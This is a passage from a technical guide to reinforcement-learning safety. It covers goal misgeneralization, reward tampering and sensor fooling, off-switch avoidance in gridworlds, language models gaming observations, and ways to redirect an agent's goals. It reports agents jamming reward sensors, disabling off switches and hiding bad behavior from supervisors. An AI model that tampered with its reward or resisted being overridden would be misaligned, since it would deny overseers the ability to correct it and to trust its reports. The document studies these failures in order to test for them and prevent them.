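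The paper's first theorem generalizes this example. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, $\beta$ their share in deployment, and $C$ a return that pursuing the proxy can lose in such a level. Returns lie between 0 and 1. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than $\beta C$. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

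*Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it. By the second theorem, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this measure is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment. This is because the policy can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy has no regret on any level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of perfect therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

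Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with PPO agents in three grid mazes. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish that usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
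| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly train the agent on them. In the corner maze, all of these methods worked when 1% of the levels were separating levels. The most advanced, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it worked in all three mazes even at 0.001%.

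In practice, nobody knows the best possible return, so the program must estimate it, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Suppose a level has three chests, but the agent spends so much time collecting keys that it has never opened more than one chest. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 2, so the program discards a level that the agent needs for training. With this kind of estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests maze. Using a critic to estimate the best return might help, but a critic like CoinRun's, which ignores a moved coin, would make a similar mistake.

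The guarantee assumes that training finds the worst levels and that those levels include everything the agent will meet in deployment. When no levels initially separated the goals, the methods could succeed only if the edits could create some that did. The reward also has to be correct in these rare levels. If CoinRun's designers had written a program that rewarded the agent for touching the end wall, it would have given the same rewards as the correct program throughout ordinary training. In levels with moved coins, the regret it computed for an agent that ran past the coin would have been zero.

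## Test for reward tampering and resistance to being overridden

The remedies in the last section rely on a scoring program that gives the right reward, and on people who can step in when it doesn't. A capable agent might interfere with either. Researchers often discuss the two kinds of interference together, but an inspector should test for them separately, because some agents do one and not the other. One test should check whether the agent gains by altering the process that produces its reward, and the other whether it gains by avoiding human intervention.

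### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, don't count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly written reward, as the soccer agent does by touching the ball over and over. Rewriting the reward program would be tampering, and this isn't always far-fetched. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score. (Exploiting errors in a learned value function is a different problem, because it leaves the reward process alone, while a language model that grades its own work has an unusually direct way to tamper.)

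Their main example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each $\Theta$ is a setting of either 1 or −1. The owner wants diamonds, but the settings start out reversed, at 1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A tile that represents the user corrects both settings when the agent steps on it. This tile is in the agent's way, but the agent can walk around it. Two other tiles flip one setting each.

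Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one rock and one diamond and that only the final reward counts. Here are four possible plans:

| Plan | Reward received | Score under the starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Walk round the user, bring the rock | 1 | 1 |
| Visit the user, bring the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the user, bring the rock | −1 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond setting, bring both | 2 | 0 |

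A *standard reward maximizer* picks the plan with the highest reward received, so it sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything.

*Current-reward optimization* removes the gain from tampering. The agent still predicts what each plan would lead to, but it judges all those futures by the reward function it has now. At step $k$ it maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

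where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings in force at that step. Flipping the diamond setting and bringing both objects now scores 0, because the diamond cancels out the rock. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this approach in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

How such an agent treats the user depends on whether it takes later changes to its goal into account. An agent that anticipates them predicts that, after visiting the user, it would want to bring the diamond. That plan scores −1, so the agent walks round the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too, even though the agent doesn't inflate its reward, because it blocks the user from correcting its reward function.

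An agent that ignores later changes makes plans as if it will always have its present goal. It expects to bring the rock whether or not it steps on the user's tile, and both plans score 1, so it has no reason to avoid the tile. When it steps there, the settings change, and it plans again with the new settings and collects diamonds, as the owner intended. But it doesn't seek correction, so if the user's tile were in a far corner, the agent would go on collecting rocks.

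The agent that anticipates changes to its reward function protects the function, so an owner worried about accidental damage may prefer it. But an owner who expects to correct mistakes needs the agent that ignores such changes.

Compensation can also make an agent that anticipates changes indifferent to them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, propose giving the agent a one-off reward at the moment of the change, equal to the value of its situation under the old reward function minus the value under the new one. Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 3, which is worth 9, and the new reward function makes that cell worth 4. The agent receives 5, so it expects 9 in total and has nothing to gain by causing or preventing the change. This works only if both value estimates are right. If cell 3 is really worth 6 under the new function, the agent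 gains 2 by causing the change.

### Feedback as evidence

Another approach is to have the agent maximize the reward that the user intends, which it doesn't know, and treat the user's corrections as evidence about it. On the grid, if this agent knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It gains nothing from faking the evidence, because that wouldn't change what the user intends.

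The agent has to interpret feedback without ever observing the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the two are related. The designer has to specify the relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also can't rule out that the agent would gather evidence in harmful ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

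The designer can avoid specifying that relation by using the feedback the agent would have received under a fixed, harmless policy. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point whenever a human spot check finds that a wristband decision was wrong. The robot averages about 0.50 points per person if it goes by how old people look, and 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband.

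Armstrong and O'Rourke instead reward each drink according to whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't affect this reward, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

### What the results assume

Everitt and colleagues derive these results for agents that plan perfectly, and they leave tests on trained agents to later work. They draw a diagram of what each action can influence. If no path leads from an action through the reward function to the reward being maximized, the agent has no incentive to influence the reward function. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't show that one exists. For current-reward agents, the argument rests on three assumptions:

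| Assumption | Meaning | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Others can read it, so the agent edits it to convince them that it will cooperate |
| Uninformative | The reward function contains no information about how the environment will behave | The user's reaction to an edit tells the agent something useful |
| State-based | Rewards depend on the state, not on the reward function's own settings | The reward function pays a bonus for keeping one of its settings |

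Under all three assumptions, an agent that anticipates changes to its reward function may have a reason to preserve the function, but not to alter it. An agent that ignores changes has no reason to influence the function at all. This result holds even without the second assumption, because the agent plans as if it will never look at later versions of the function.

### Judging imagined futures takes a model

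An agent must predict a future before it can judge that future by its present reward function. In Everitt and colleagues' pseudo-code, both current-reward agents take as input a model that predicts states and a reward function they can apply to any state. The agent that anticipates changes to its reward function must also predict those changes, and it works backwards from the last step.

An ordinary Q-learner or policy-gradient agent has neither. After each step it receives a number from whichever reward function is in effect. If it flips the diamond setting and brings both objects, it receives 2 and can't find out that the starting settings would have given 0. A designer could partly fix this without a learned model by storing the states the agent visits and rescoring them with the current function before each update. That would cover only the futures the agent had already tried, and the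 designer would need a trustworthy copy of the function.

Planning with a model doesn't by itself prevent reward tampering. The standard reward maximizer in the pseudo-code also plans with a model, but its model predicts the reward it will receive. MuZero's model does the same, so if its training data included tampering, it would learn to predict high rewards for tampering.

A model can even make it easier for an agent to discover how to tamper with its reward. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes an experiment in which a planner searched a maze for a tile that dispensed rewards. Another tile let it change its sensors so that every reward read as about 10¹⁶. The planner, which looked six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser until the sensor tile came within six steps. It then went straight to the sensor tile and did nothing useful afterwards. A Q-learner would have had to step on that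 tile by chance to learn what it did.

### Fooling the reward function's inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and feed it false information. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent and the reward function receive a view of only four tiles near the agent. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by visiting a certain tile, which is like taping a small picture to its camera. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Evaluating this future with the current reward function doesn't prevent the tampering, because that function counts the fakes too.

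If the agent needs the reward function's camera to navigate, it has some reason to keep the view accurate. That reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera.

Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy of applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a picture to its camera can still believe that the goal area is empty. The remedy requires a model that tracks such beliefs and a reward function that reads them correctly. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behavior. Byrnes has a very similar worry about attaching a fixed cost module to latent states that keep changing.

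In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a test of this kind on language models that chose moves based on a text picture of a grid. In one task, the agent waters tomatoes but can also make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.26 but earned only 3.41 on a hidden measure of the real task. They say this is consistent with exploiting the observations. The prompt didn't explain the task, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model understood what it was doing.

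### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, also treat reward as evidence, but they add a restriction on which actions the agent may take. Their agent takes a single action, receives a single reward, and has two sets of beliefs. $B(r|s)$ is the probability that its sensor will report reward $r$ in state $s$. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the user's true utility function, which rates how good each state is. From $C(u)$ the agent can calculate $C(r|s)$, the probability that the true utility of state $s$ is $r$. The agent may take an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward,

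$$B(r|s) = C(r|s)$$

Suppose a chess agent could jam its sensor so that it always reports a win. $B$ would then assign a probability of nearly 1 to a reported win. $C$ would assign only the probability that the position really is a win, so the restriction forbids jamming the sensor. The designer doesn't need to list the actions that count as tampering.

The restriction is essential because an agent that learns from reward can tamper with what it learns. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the user dislikes losing (a utility of −1) and a 1/3 chance that the user likes it (+1), while a neutral result has a utility of 0. Without the restriction, the agent prefers to lose and jam its sensor at 1, because it would treat a reading of 1 as proof that the user likes losing and give this plan a score of 1. With the restriction, losing scores −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers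 the neutral result.

Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of every permitted action $a$ reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s|a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reported reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by changing it. In a toy experiment with 20 states, a standard agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with a working sensor.

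The theorem covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence of decisions is an open problem. It also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor works. In the experiment, the program obtained $C$ from $B$ using two states in which the sensor was known to work. Like current-reward optimization, the method needs a model that the agent can query, which a plain Q-table doesn't provide.

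### The off-switch test

An off switch is easy to install, but according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid deactivation. Researchers call such an agent *safely interruptible*. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) adds that the agent shouldn't seek interruptions either.

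Their test is another small grid. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. One cell on the way has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first pressing a button, but that makes the route longer. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a score of 42 for the direct route, if nothing interrupts the agent, and 38 for the detour to the button.

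An interrupted agent scores −100, so with a 50% chance of interruption the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29. An agent that maximizes its average reward therefore presses the button, and it does so whenever the chance of interruption is above about 3%. An inspector can train copies of an agent with different chances of interruption and see whether the route changes. A safely interruptible agent should take the direct route whatever the chance.

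### Where overrides enter the equations

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish the action a policy selects from the action the agent carries out. They write $P_A(a|\pi,s)$ for the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. If a supervisor never interferes, this probability equals $\pi(a|s)$.

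Direct reward maximization looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim P_A(\cdot|\pi,s_t)$$

Evolution strategies try out many variations of a policy and move toward those that earn a higher return. The return depends on the actions the agent carries out, so any override that lowers it counts against the policy.

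Q-learning aims for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, whose only terms are the reward $R(s,a)$ and the discounted value of the next state, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$, and $P_A$ appears in neither. If a supervisor replaces "right" with "left", the Q-learner updates the entry for "left", so what it learns about "left" is still correct. It values the next state by the best action there, as if it were free to take that action. On the off-switch grid, it compares 42 with 38 and goes directly to the goal. Langlois and Everitt prove that tabular Q-learning converges to the values for the environment without overrides, as long as the agent keeps carrying out every action in every state. A supervisor who always blocks an action breaks this condition, because the agent gets no data about that action.

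The value of 42 overestimates the return from the direct route, which averages −29. The usual check on a critic, which compares its values with the returns that followed, would flag this as an error. But this error makes the agent safe to interrupt, and correcting it would give the agent a reason to press the button.

### Off switches and whisky

*Sarsa* is a relative of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action $a'$:

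$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

When a supervisor can override the agent's actions, Sarsa can choose $a'$ in two ways. *Virtual Sarsa* draws it from the agent's own policy, so overrides don't affect the learned values, as in Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent carries out next, so its values include the effects of later overrides, but the agent still chooses its current action as if nobody will change it. Empirical Sarsa therefore gives the agent a reason to stay away from places where supervisors intervene, but not to pick its current action to avoid an override. Direct reward maximization gives the agent a reason to do both.

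Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on the off-switch grid and on one with a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. These are the policies the agents learned:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
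| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm responded correctly to both a supervisor's overrides and damage to its own control over its actions, because an agent that ignores the first also ignores the second. Virtual Sarsa sometimes switched strategies during training on the off-switch grid, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. In another experiment, evolution strategies learned to hide bad behavior from a supervisor, while Q-learning did not.

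The designer can get both right by choosing which action the agent learns from. If the whisky agent learns from the action it chose instead of the random one that replaced it, the whisky's effect becomes part of how the environment works, since choosing "right" after a drink often doesn't move the agent right. Q-learning would then avoid the whisky.

The same choice would spoil the off-switch result. If the log records that the agent chose to move and stayed frozen, a Q-learning agent learns that the cell is a trap and presses the button. An inspector has to check what the training code records as well as which algorithm it uses. The same probably applies to planners, which Langlois and Everitt did not test. If a planner's model learned from the actions the planner chose, the model would predict the freezing, and the planner would avoid it.

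### On-policy and off-policy learning

Earlier work distinguished between off-policy and on-policy algorithms instead. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning, for example, learns the values of the best actions while sometimes acting at random. An *on-policy* algorithm learns about the policy it is following. Leike and colleagues wrote that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning are safely interruptible if the supervisor overrides the agent's actions, while on-policy ones such as Sarsa and policy gradients are not, although a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

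Documentation that describes an agent as on-policy isn't enough to predict how the agent will treat its off switch. Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides while the other two respond to them. The response depends on whether overrides affect the quantity that the algorithm optimizes.

### What remains untested for policy gradients

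DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* (2017) reports the best-known comparison of deep agents. An actor-critic agent called A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a deep Q-learning agent, went directly to the goal. This fits the theory, but the two agents differ in many other ways.

A more general reason to expect policy gradients to respond to later overrides is that they scale each update by the return the agent actually received. On the off-switch grid, the agent would receive an average return of −29 for the direct route and 38 for the detour.

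Langlois and Everitt tested a policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, only in an appendix, on a task with a single decision. The agent chooses between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the override favors whichever options the policy makes less likely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best option, and their reward after the override averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to choose mostly the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the best two options and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the override nor exploited it.

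Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE to future work. The task has no later states, so it can't test whether the agent would disable an off switch. They report no policy-gradient results for the off-switch or whisky grids.

More recent results for language models are hard to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao ran four models on the off-switch grid without training them on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum. But in its written reasoning, it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect, and when it froze there, it concluded that it had picked the item up. GPT-5-mini scored −17.77 on the hidden measure, but it also did badly at the task itself, with a visible reward of −33.36, so its low safety score isn't good evidence that it resists interruption. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning,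 but on other grids.

### Ignoring the off switch doesn't prevent tampering

Suppose that stepping left in cell 1 of the corridor jams the scoring program, so that it records 10 for that step and every later one. Nothing else changes, and the episode continues. Jamming the program is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. In cell 4, one step from the coin, "right" is worth 10, while going back to jam the program is worth 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9. A Q-learner that has tried the jam often enough will choose "left" over going to the coin in every cell.

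The same Q-learner would ignore a supervisor who sometimes overrode its moves, because the Bellman optimality equation leaves out who picks the next action. But the equation does include the next state and the rewards that follow, and jamming the program affects both. The Q-learner would therefore assign jamming a high value, as it would any other action that led to high reward.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to its goal. That would solve only half of the problem, because the rewards it learns from would still come from the jammed program. A current-reward planner would apply the original reward function to the predicted states, find no coin in cell 1, and walk to the right.

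A policy-gradient agent can also learn to jam the program, but only if it tries this before it settles on "always right". As Turner argued, training can't reinforce an action that the agent never takes. An agent that never tampered in training may therefore just not have come across the opportunity. To test for this, the inspector can put the agent in a sandbox where it can easily reach the scoring program, make sure it experiences the jam a few times, and let it keep learning. A second copy of the program, out of the agent's reach, shows how much of the recorded reward is real.

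The three kinds of agent would leave different evidence of what they had learned. The Q-table would contain a value of 100 in a corridor where the only prize is worth 10. The reward-predicting planner's log would show a long run of predicted rewards of 10 with no coin present. The policy would contain only "left" in each cell, just as it would if the owner had moved the coin.

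## Change what the agent pursues

Once tests show that an agent pursues the wrong goal, its owner has to correct it. How hard that is depends on which part of the agent decides its actions. Suppose the owner moves the coin in the corridor from cell 5 to cell 1. Entering cell 1 now earns 10 and ends the episode, and cell 5 becomes an ordinary cell next to a wall.

### Replace a planner's reward

A planner with a separate reward function needs only one edit, and it uses the new function the next time it plans. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) counts this as an advantage of planning, because the agent can reuse what it has learned about its environment for a different reward without further training. (A planner that practices current-reward optimization and anticipates the replacement may try to prevent it.)

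Old leaf evaluations can make a planner act wrongly even when its reward function is correct. Suppose the planner looks one step ahead and still values cells 2, 3 and 4 at 8.1, 9 and 10. It values cell 5 at 0, because episodes used to end there. In cell 3, "left" scores 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and "right" scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the planner goes right. In cell 4, "right" scores 0 and "left" scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it goes back. It will walk between cells 3 and 4 forever.

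A planner that searches two steps ahead from cell 3 finds the coin. Going left twice scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, and no other plan scores more than 7.29. In this corridor, the planner always chooses the new reward if its search is deep enough to reach it. Otherwise, the owner has to update the leaf evaluations too. The planner's model can be used to recompute the value of every cell without the agent having to walk there.

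### Why learned planners often fail to adapt

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) tests whether model-based agents adapt to a changed reward. Each environment has two goals, which at first give rewards of 4 and 2. After the agent has learned this, the first goal's reward drops to 1. The agent then trains only in a small zone around that goal, and leaving the zone ends the episode. An agent that uses its model well should work out that the other goal is now better from almost everywhere else.

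In a small grid, three model-based agents learned the original task equally well, but only one adapted when the task changed. That agent used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states, including those it no longer visited. The second updated only the value of its current state, so its values elsewhere stayed out of date. The third had learned to predict two steps ahead under its own behavior, so its predictions elsewhere still assumed the old policy. The two that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, much like the one-step planner in the corridor. A version of Sarsa, which has no model, did better than both because it kept going to the first goal and collecting the reward of 1.

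Wan and colleagues then tested two deep agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated robot arm controlled from images, and neither adapted. When the agents kept their old training data, they continued to overestimate the first goal's reward. When the researchers cleared the data, DreamerV2 learned the new reward, but its reward predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. An earlier study had found that MuZero also failed this kind of test. As a compromise, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding old data only near the places where new data arrives.

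These agents had to discover the new reward from experience. An owner who can write the new reward function directly avoids that problem, but still has to deal with old values and any errors in the model. In *JEPA-TTT* (2026), a planner scores predicted futures with a reward module that stays fixed after training. When the environment's dynamics changed, the outdated model predicted a higher return for the plan that did worse in reality. Updating only the model restored the correct ranking of the plans. *JEPA-TTT* also froze the network that encodes images, so the reward module's inputs kept their meaning. This addresses Byrnes's worry about attaching a fixed objective to changing latent states.

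### Spread a new reward through Q-values

A Q-learner has no separate reward function to replace. The owner can change the program that scores its actions, but the agent then has to relearn its values. Suppose the corridor agent starts each episode in cell 3, always takes the action with the higher value, and goes left when they tie. Its step size is 1. Each entry below gives the value of "left", then "right".

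| Time | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Steps to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first episode | 6.56, 8.1 | 7.29, 9 | 8.1, 10 | 0, 0 | |
| After the first episode | 10, 6.56 | 5.90, 7.29 | 6.56, 0 | 7.29, 0 | 10 |
| After the second episode | 10, 6.56 | 9, 5.90 | 5.31, 0 | 7.29, 0 | 4 |
| Correct values | 10, 8.1 | 9, 7.29 | 8.1, 6.56 | 7.29, 6.56 | 2 |

In the first episode, the agent walks to cell 5, finds no coin and lowers the value of "right" in cell 4 to 0. But "right" in cell 3 is still worth 9 in its table, so when the agent gets back to cell 3, it goes right again. It has to gradually lower the old values before it reaches the coin on its tenth step.

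From the third episode on, the agent takes the shortest route, and "left" has the higher value in every cell. The owner has corrected the behavior, but many of the values are still wrong, and the agent no longer visits the states where it could correct them. The table is therefore not a reliable record of the new goal. For example, the subtraction described earlier would give a false reward of 5.31 − 0.9 × 9 = −2.79 for stepping left in cell 4.

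### Store features instead of rewards

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a kind of value function that separates the reward from the rest. The designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of features $\phi$, such as "entered the left end", with weights $w$. Instead of expected reward, the agent learns its *successor features* $\psi$, which are the discounted features it expects to encounter:

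$$r = \phi\cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_t + \gamma\phi_{t+1} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+2} + \dots\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

The owner changes the reward by changing $w$ and gets the new Q-values by multiplication. The belief maps described earlier are a special case, with one feature for every combination of state and action.

For a corridor example, suppose that entering either end finishes the episode, so that moving the coin changes only the reward. The agent has stored successor features for two policies. In cell 3 they are:

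| Stored policy | First step | Left-end feature | Right-end feature | Q, coin on the right | Q, coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | right | 0 | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
| Always right | left | 0 | 0.729 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Always left | right | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Always left | left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The agent scores each first step with the higher of the values its stored policies give that step. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalized policy improvement*. With the coin on the left, "left" scores 9 and "right" scores 7.29, so the agent turns round at once.

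If it had stored only "always right", both steps would score 0. The new Q-values would be accurate, but they would describe a policy that never reaches the coin from cell 3, so they would not favor going left. A new reward therefore takes effect immediately only if the agent already has a policy that does reasonably well under it. Barreto and colleagues prove guarantees about how well the agent performs before any new learning, and their method clearly beat the alternatives in a series of navigation tasks and on a simulated robot arm. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) addresses which policies to store.

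The features also have to cover whatever the owner later cares about. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) notes that all the tasks are meant to share the same features. If no feature records whether a vase is broken, the owner can't penalize breaking it by changing $w$. In CoinRun, separate features for the coin and the end wall would have let the designers set the wall's weight to zero, but they would first have had to notice that the coin might not always be at the wall.

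### Retrain a policy

The corridor policy "always go right" contains no reward to replace, and retraining it can be difficult. If it still goes left 1% of the time, the chance of walking straight from cell 3 to the new coin is 1 in 10,000. REINFORCE scales its updates by the return, which is zero until the agent reaches the coin, so the policy doesn't change before then.

Even an outdated critic can help here. When an actor-critic agent steps right from cell 4 and finds nothing, it computes $\delta$ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which makes "right" less likely. The owner could also start some episodes next to the coin, or train the policy to imitate examples of going left. As with the moved coins in CoinRun, the retraining has to include situations where the old and new goals require different actions.

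### Edit a policy's activations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect a policy without retraining it. They used one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with cheese always placed in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads toward the top-right corner. In mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice depends partly on the layout.

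The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 with high activations around the cheese. To test these 11, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. At the squares where the agent had to choose, this changed its most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

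They then set one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, the result averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

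These figures are probabilities per step, not success rates. At 0.647 for every step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695, although it could still arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

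Mini and colleagues also recorded the difference between the agent's activations with and without the cheese, and subtracted it while the agent ran. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference didn't make it more likely. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the agent away. An owner therefore can't assume that reversing an edit will reverse its effect.

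Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Similarly, the single-activation edit may change only where the network locates the cheese, not the agent's tendency to go to it. That is enough to steer the agent, but someone who wanted it to collect gems instead would have to find each gem and write its location into the network at every step. Retraining would be more work at first, but the agent could then find gems by itself.

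### Whatever maximizes a value finds its errors

Even if the owner trains a new value function on the right reward, the agent will still tend to pick actions whose value is overestimated, such as one that happened to earn a high reward the few times it was tried. This is the *optimizer's curse*.

Imagine ten actions that are all worth 0, and a value function whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so the value function isn't biased for any particular action. But the agent picks the highest of the ten estimates, whose average is

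$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \epsilon_i\right] = \int x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx \approx 1.54 \quad\text{for } n = 10$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the error for action $i$, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With a hundred actions, the average is about 2.51.

If the agent also has an action that really is worth 1, and knows its value exactly, there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten worthless alternatives looks better. With a hundred alternatives, it is practically certain. Considering more options therefore makes this agent choose worse. The same applies to planners, as Byrnes warned, and to programs that use a learned value function to choose among pieces of generated text.

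Q-learning also builds these errors into its later estimates, because each update uses the highest value in the next state. If every state had ten such actions and each update had new errors, the overestimate would grow toward 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or about 14, with a discount of 0.9. *ADDQ* (2025) points out that the damage comes from overestimating some actions more than others, since an equal shift in every value leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

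A planner's scoring rule can make the problem worse. *VPFlow* (2026) compares several rules, including one that scores a plan by the highest value anywhere along its predicted path. That rule ignores later drops in value and can be sensitive to overestimation. If the planner compares ten plans of ten steps each, the rule picks the highest of a hundred estimates, instead of the highest of ten with one estimate per plan. *VPFlow* favors a rule that adds up the predicted gains and losses in value along the path.

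A policy that runs without a critic doesn't search for high values when it acts. But if it was trained to raise a critic's Q-values, as in SAC, it may already have learned to exploit the critic's errors.

### Double Q-learning

*Double Q-learning* trains two Q-functions. One picks the best-looking action in the next state and the other supplies that action's value:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q_2\left(s',\, \arg\max_{b} Q_1(s',b)\right)$$

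In the example with ten worthless actions, the action with the highest estimate from the first function is still overestimated by 1.54 on average. If the second function's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for that action averages 0, which is correct. If the two functions' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second function's estimate averages 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23, so most of the overestimate remains.

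This helps explain why the most common deep version, Double DQN, removes only part of the overestimation. Its second Q-function is an older copy of the first, so their errors are similar. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN's predictions with the returns it received and found that it overestimated them in 56 of 57 Atari games.

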